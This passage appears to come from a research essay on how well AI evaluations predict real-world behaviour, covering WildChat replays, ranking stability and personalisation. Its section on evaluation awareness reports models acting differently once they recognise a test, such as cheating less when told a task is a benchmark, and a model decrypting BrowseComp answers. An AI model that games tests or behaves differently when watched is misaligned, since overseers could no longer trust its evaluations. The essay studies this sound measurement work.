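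OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its system card for GPT-5.5, a safety document published with the model, again estimates rates of forbidden content from real user traffic. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests and monitoring. The evidence for the method's accuracy comes from OpenAI's work on its own models. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a six-week outside review of how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

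### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outsiders cannot replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of chats from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share their conversations. The chats date from April 2023 to May 2024, two to three years before the use they were supposed to predict. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the rates of 19 misbehaviours in these replies with the rates in real use.

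The forecasts were rough but informative. Their correlation with the actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. For the three most recent models, Williams and colleagues found that the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

An outside auditor may care more about which model is worse. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each misbehaviour and found an average correlation of 0.57 between the rankings from WildChat and those from real use. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat identified the worse of two models 64% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between two products.

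WildChat did worst on the six misbehaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the rest. This ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for eight misbehaviours that include all six, so the two figures are probably based on different measures. The weakness is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resemble an agent's work.

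Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents difficult scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The 11 models in both rankings were in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree. Both methods may reflect a general tendency to behave safely, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures. Either way, agreement between two tests doesn't show how the other companies' models behave with their users.

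### When a language model recognises the test

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of ordinary tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests. It classified only 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones that way. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions, seemed to make most of the tests recognisable.

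A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might monitor or grade it in 62% of cases in tests for scheming and 76% in tests for cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It recognised a school mathematics competition as a test almost every time when asked, but reasoned about monitoring or grading in only 1.5% of cases.

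A model's awareness that it is being tested can make the results look too favourable. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more.

It can also make test results too unfavourable. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six handled them worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Its success rate did change when it was told what the test measured, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests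 and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) informally tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. These results may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's, although they appear to contradict them, because mentioning behaviour also gives a hint about the objective. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

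The effect of evaluation awareness changes direction with the model and with the purpose the model infers for the test, so no fixed correction can remove it. Developers also publish little about the size of the effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's report that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, which an evaluator would need to know to adjust the results.

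Ability scores can also be misleading when a model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a benchmark of difficult web searches and decrypted the answers. Item response theory would count each of these as a correct answer and raise the model's estimated search ability, even though decrypting the answers didn't demonstrate that ability.

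### Whether rankings survive a change of setting

Someone choosing between agents doesn't need exact rates if the best agent in the test is also the best in use. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether the best agent stays the best, from a competition on industrial maintenance. The 149 registered teams all had to use Llama 3 70B and could change only the software around it. One track compared ways of planning a task, and the other compared ways of carrying it out. The organisers scored the entries on 11 public scenarios, then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about other kinds of equipment.

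Public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 20 planning entries and −0.13 across the 13 execution entries. The public leader on the execution track solved eight public scenarios but only five hidden ones, while two teams that solved five public scenarios solved seven hidden ones.

Patel and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance. On 11 scenarios, the score of an agent that solves 55% on average has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points from chance alone. The 13 entries had only five different public scores. A ranking based on so few scenarios could easily miss real differences between the entries.

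*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with the same lead author, gives a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and rightly calls the result "suggestive only". Yet it also counts the result as partial support for its main claim, that leaderboards should rank agents by how well their position in one test predicts their position in another. The planning result is better evidence for this claim, because the ranking largely held. The average planning score still fell from 54% to 43%, so a buyer would have chosen reasonably well but expected too much.

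A model can answer the same prompt differently in a test and in use. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, where the apps could draw on information about the user. They also sent the prompts directly to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. When asked for five companies, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time in the direct test and 35% of the time in users' accounts.

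This is a fall from 2.6 to −0.6 in log-odds, a very large change for a choice model fitted to the direct answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to personalisation. The apps' instructions, which the direct test also left out, may have contributed.

To avoid the cost of running a whole benchmark in users' accounts, Wang and colleagues gave the models invented user profiles or samples of past chats and tested them on 514 MMLU questions. Scores varied enough between simulated users to cover the 3.7-percentage-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. They conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such a ranking. That would happen only if it affected some models more than others, because a loss of three points for every model would leave the order unchanged.

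### Checking a fitted parameter against logs

Of these forecasts, only the line relating test scores to real rates applies fitted parameters from a test to deployment. Its parameters describe a relation between two failure rates, not an ability, a utility or a majority force. Researchers have mostly checked those three against more test data, such as other benchmark tasks, other hypothetical choices and simulated groups.

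Deployment logs would be a harder test, both because they are private and because users adapt their requests to what a language model can do. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 receives tasks with a difficulty of 0, so it succeeds 73% of the time. Its successor has an ability of 2, and users respond by giving it tasks with a difficulty of 1. The success rate in the logs is still 73%, although the odds of success on any given task have risen by a factor of 2.7. To detect the improvement, an evaluator would need to estimate the difficulty of real requests, most of which have no answer key.

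Replaying old conversations partly solves this problem, because both models then face the same requests. An evaluator could estimate two models' abilities from a benchmark, predict how often each would succeed on a sample of real requests, and have people judge the replies. The same approach could test utilities. A travel company could estimate a model's willingness to pay for a harbour view from its choices between artificial pairs of rooms, then replay customers' actual requests and check whether the estimate predicts which hotels the model recommends.
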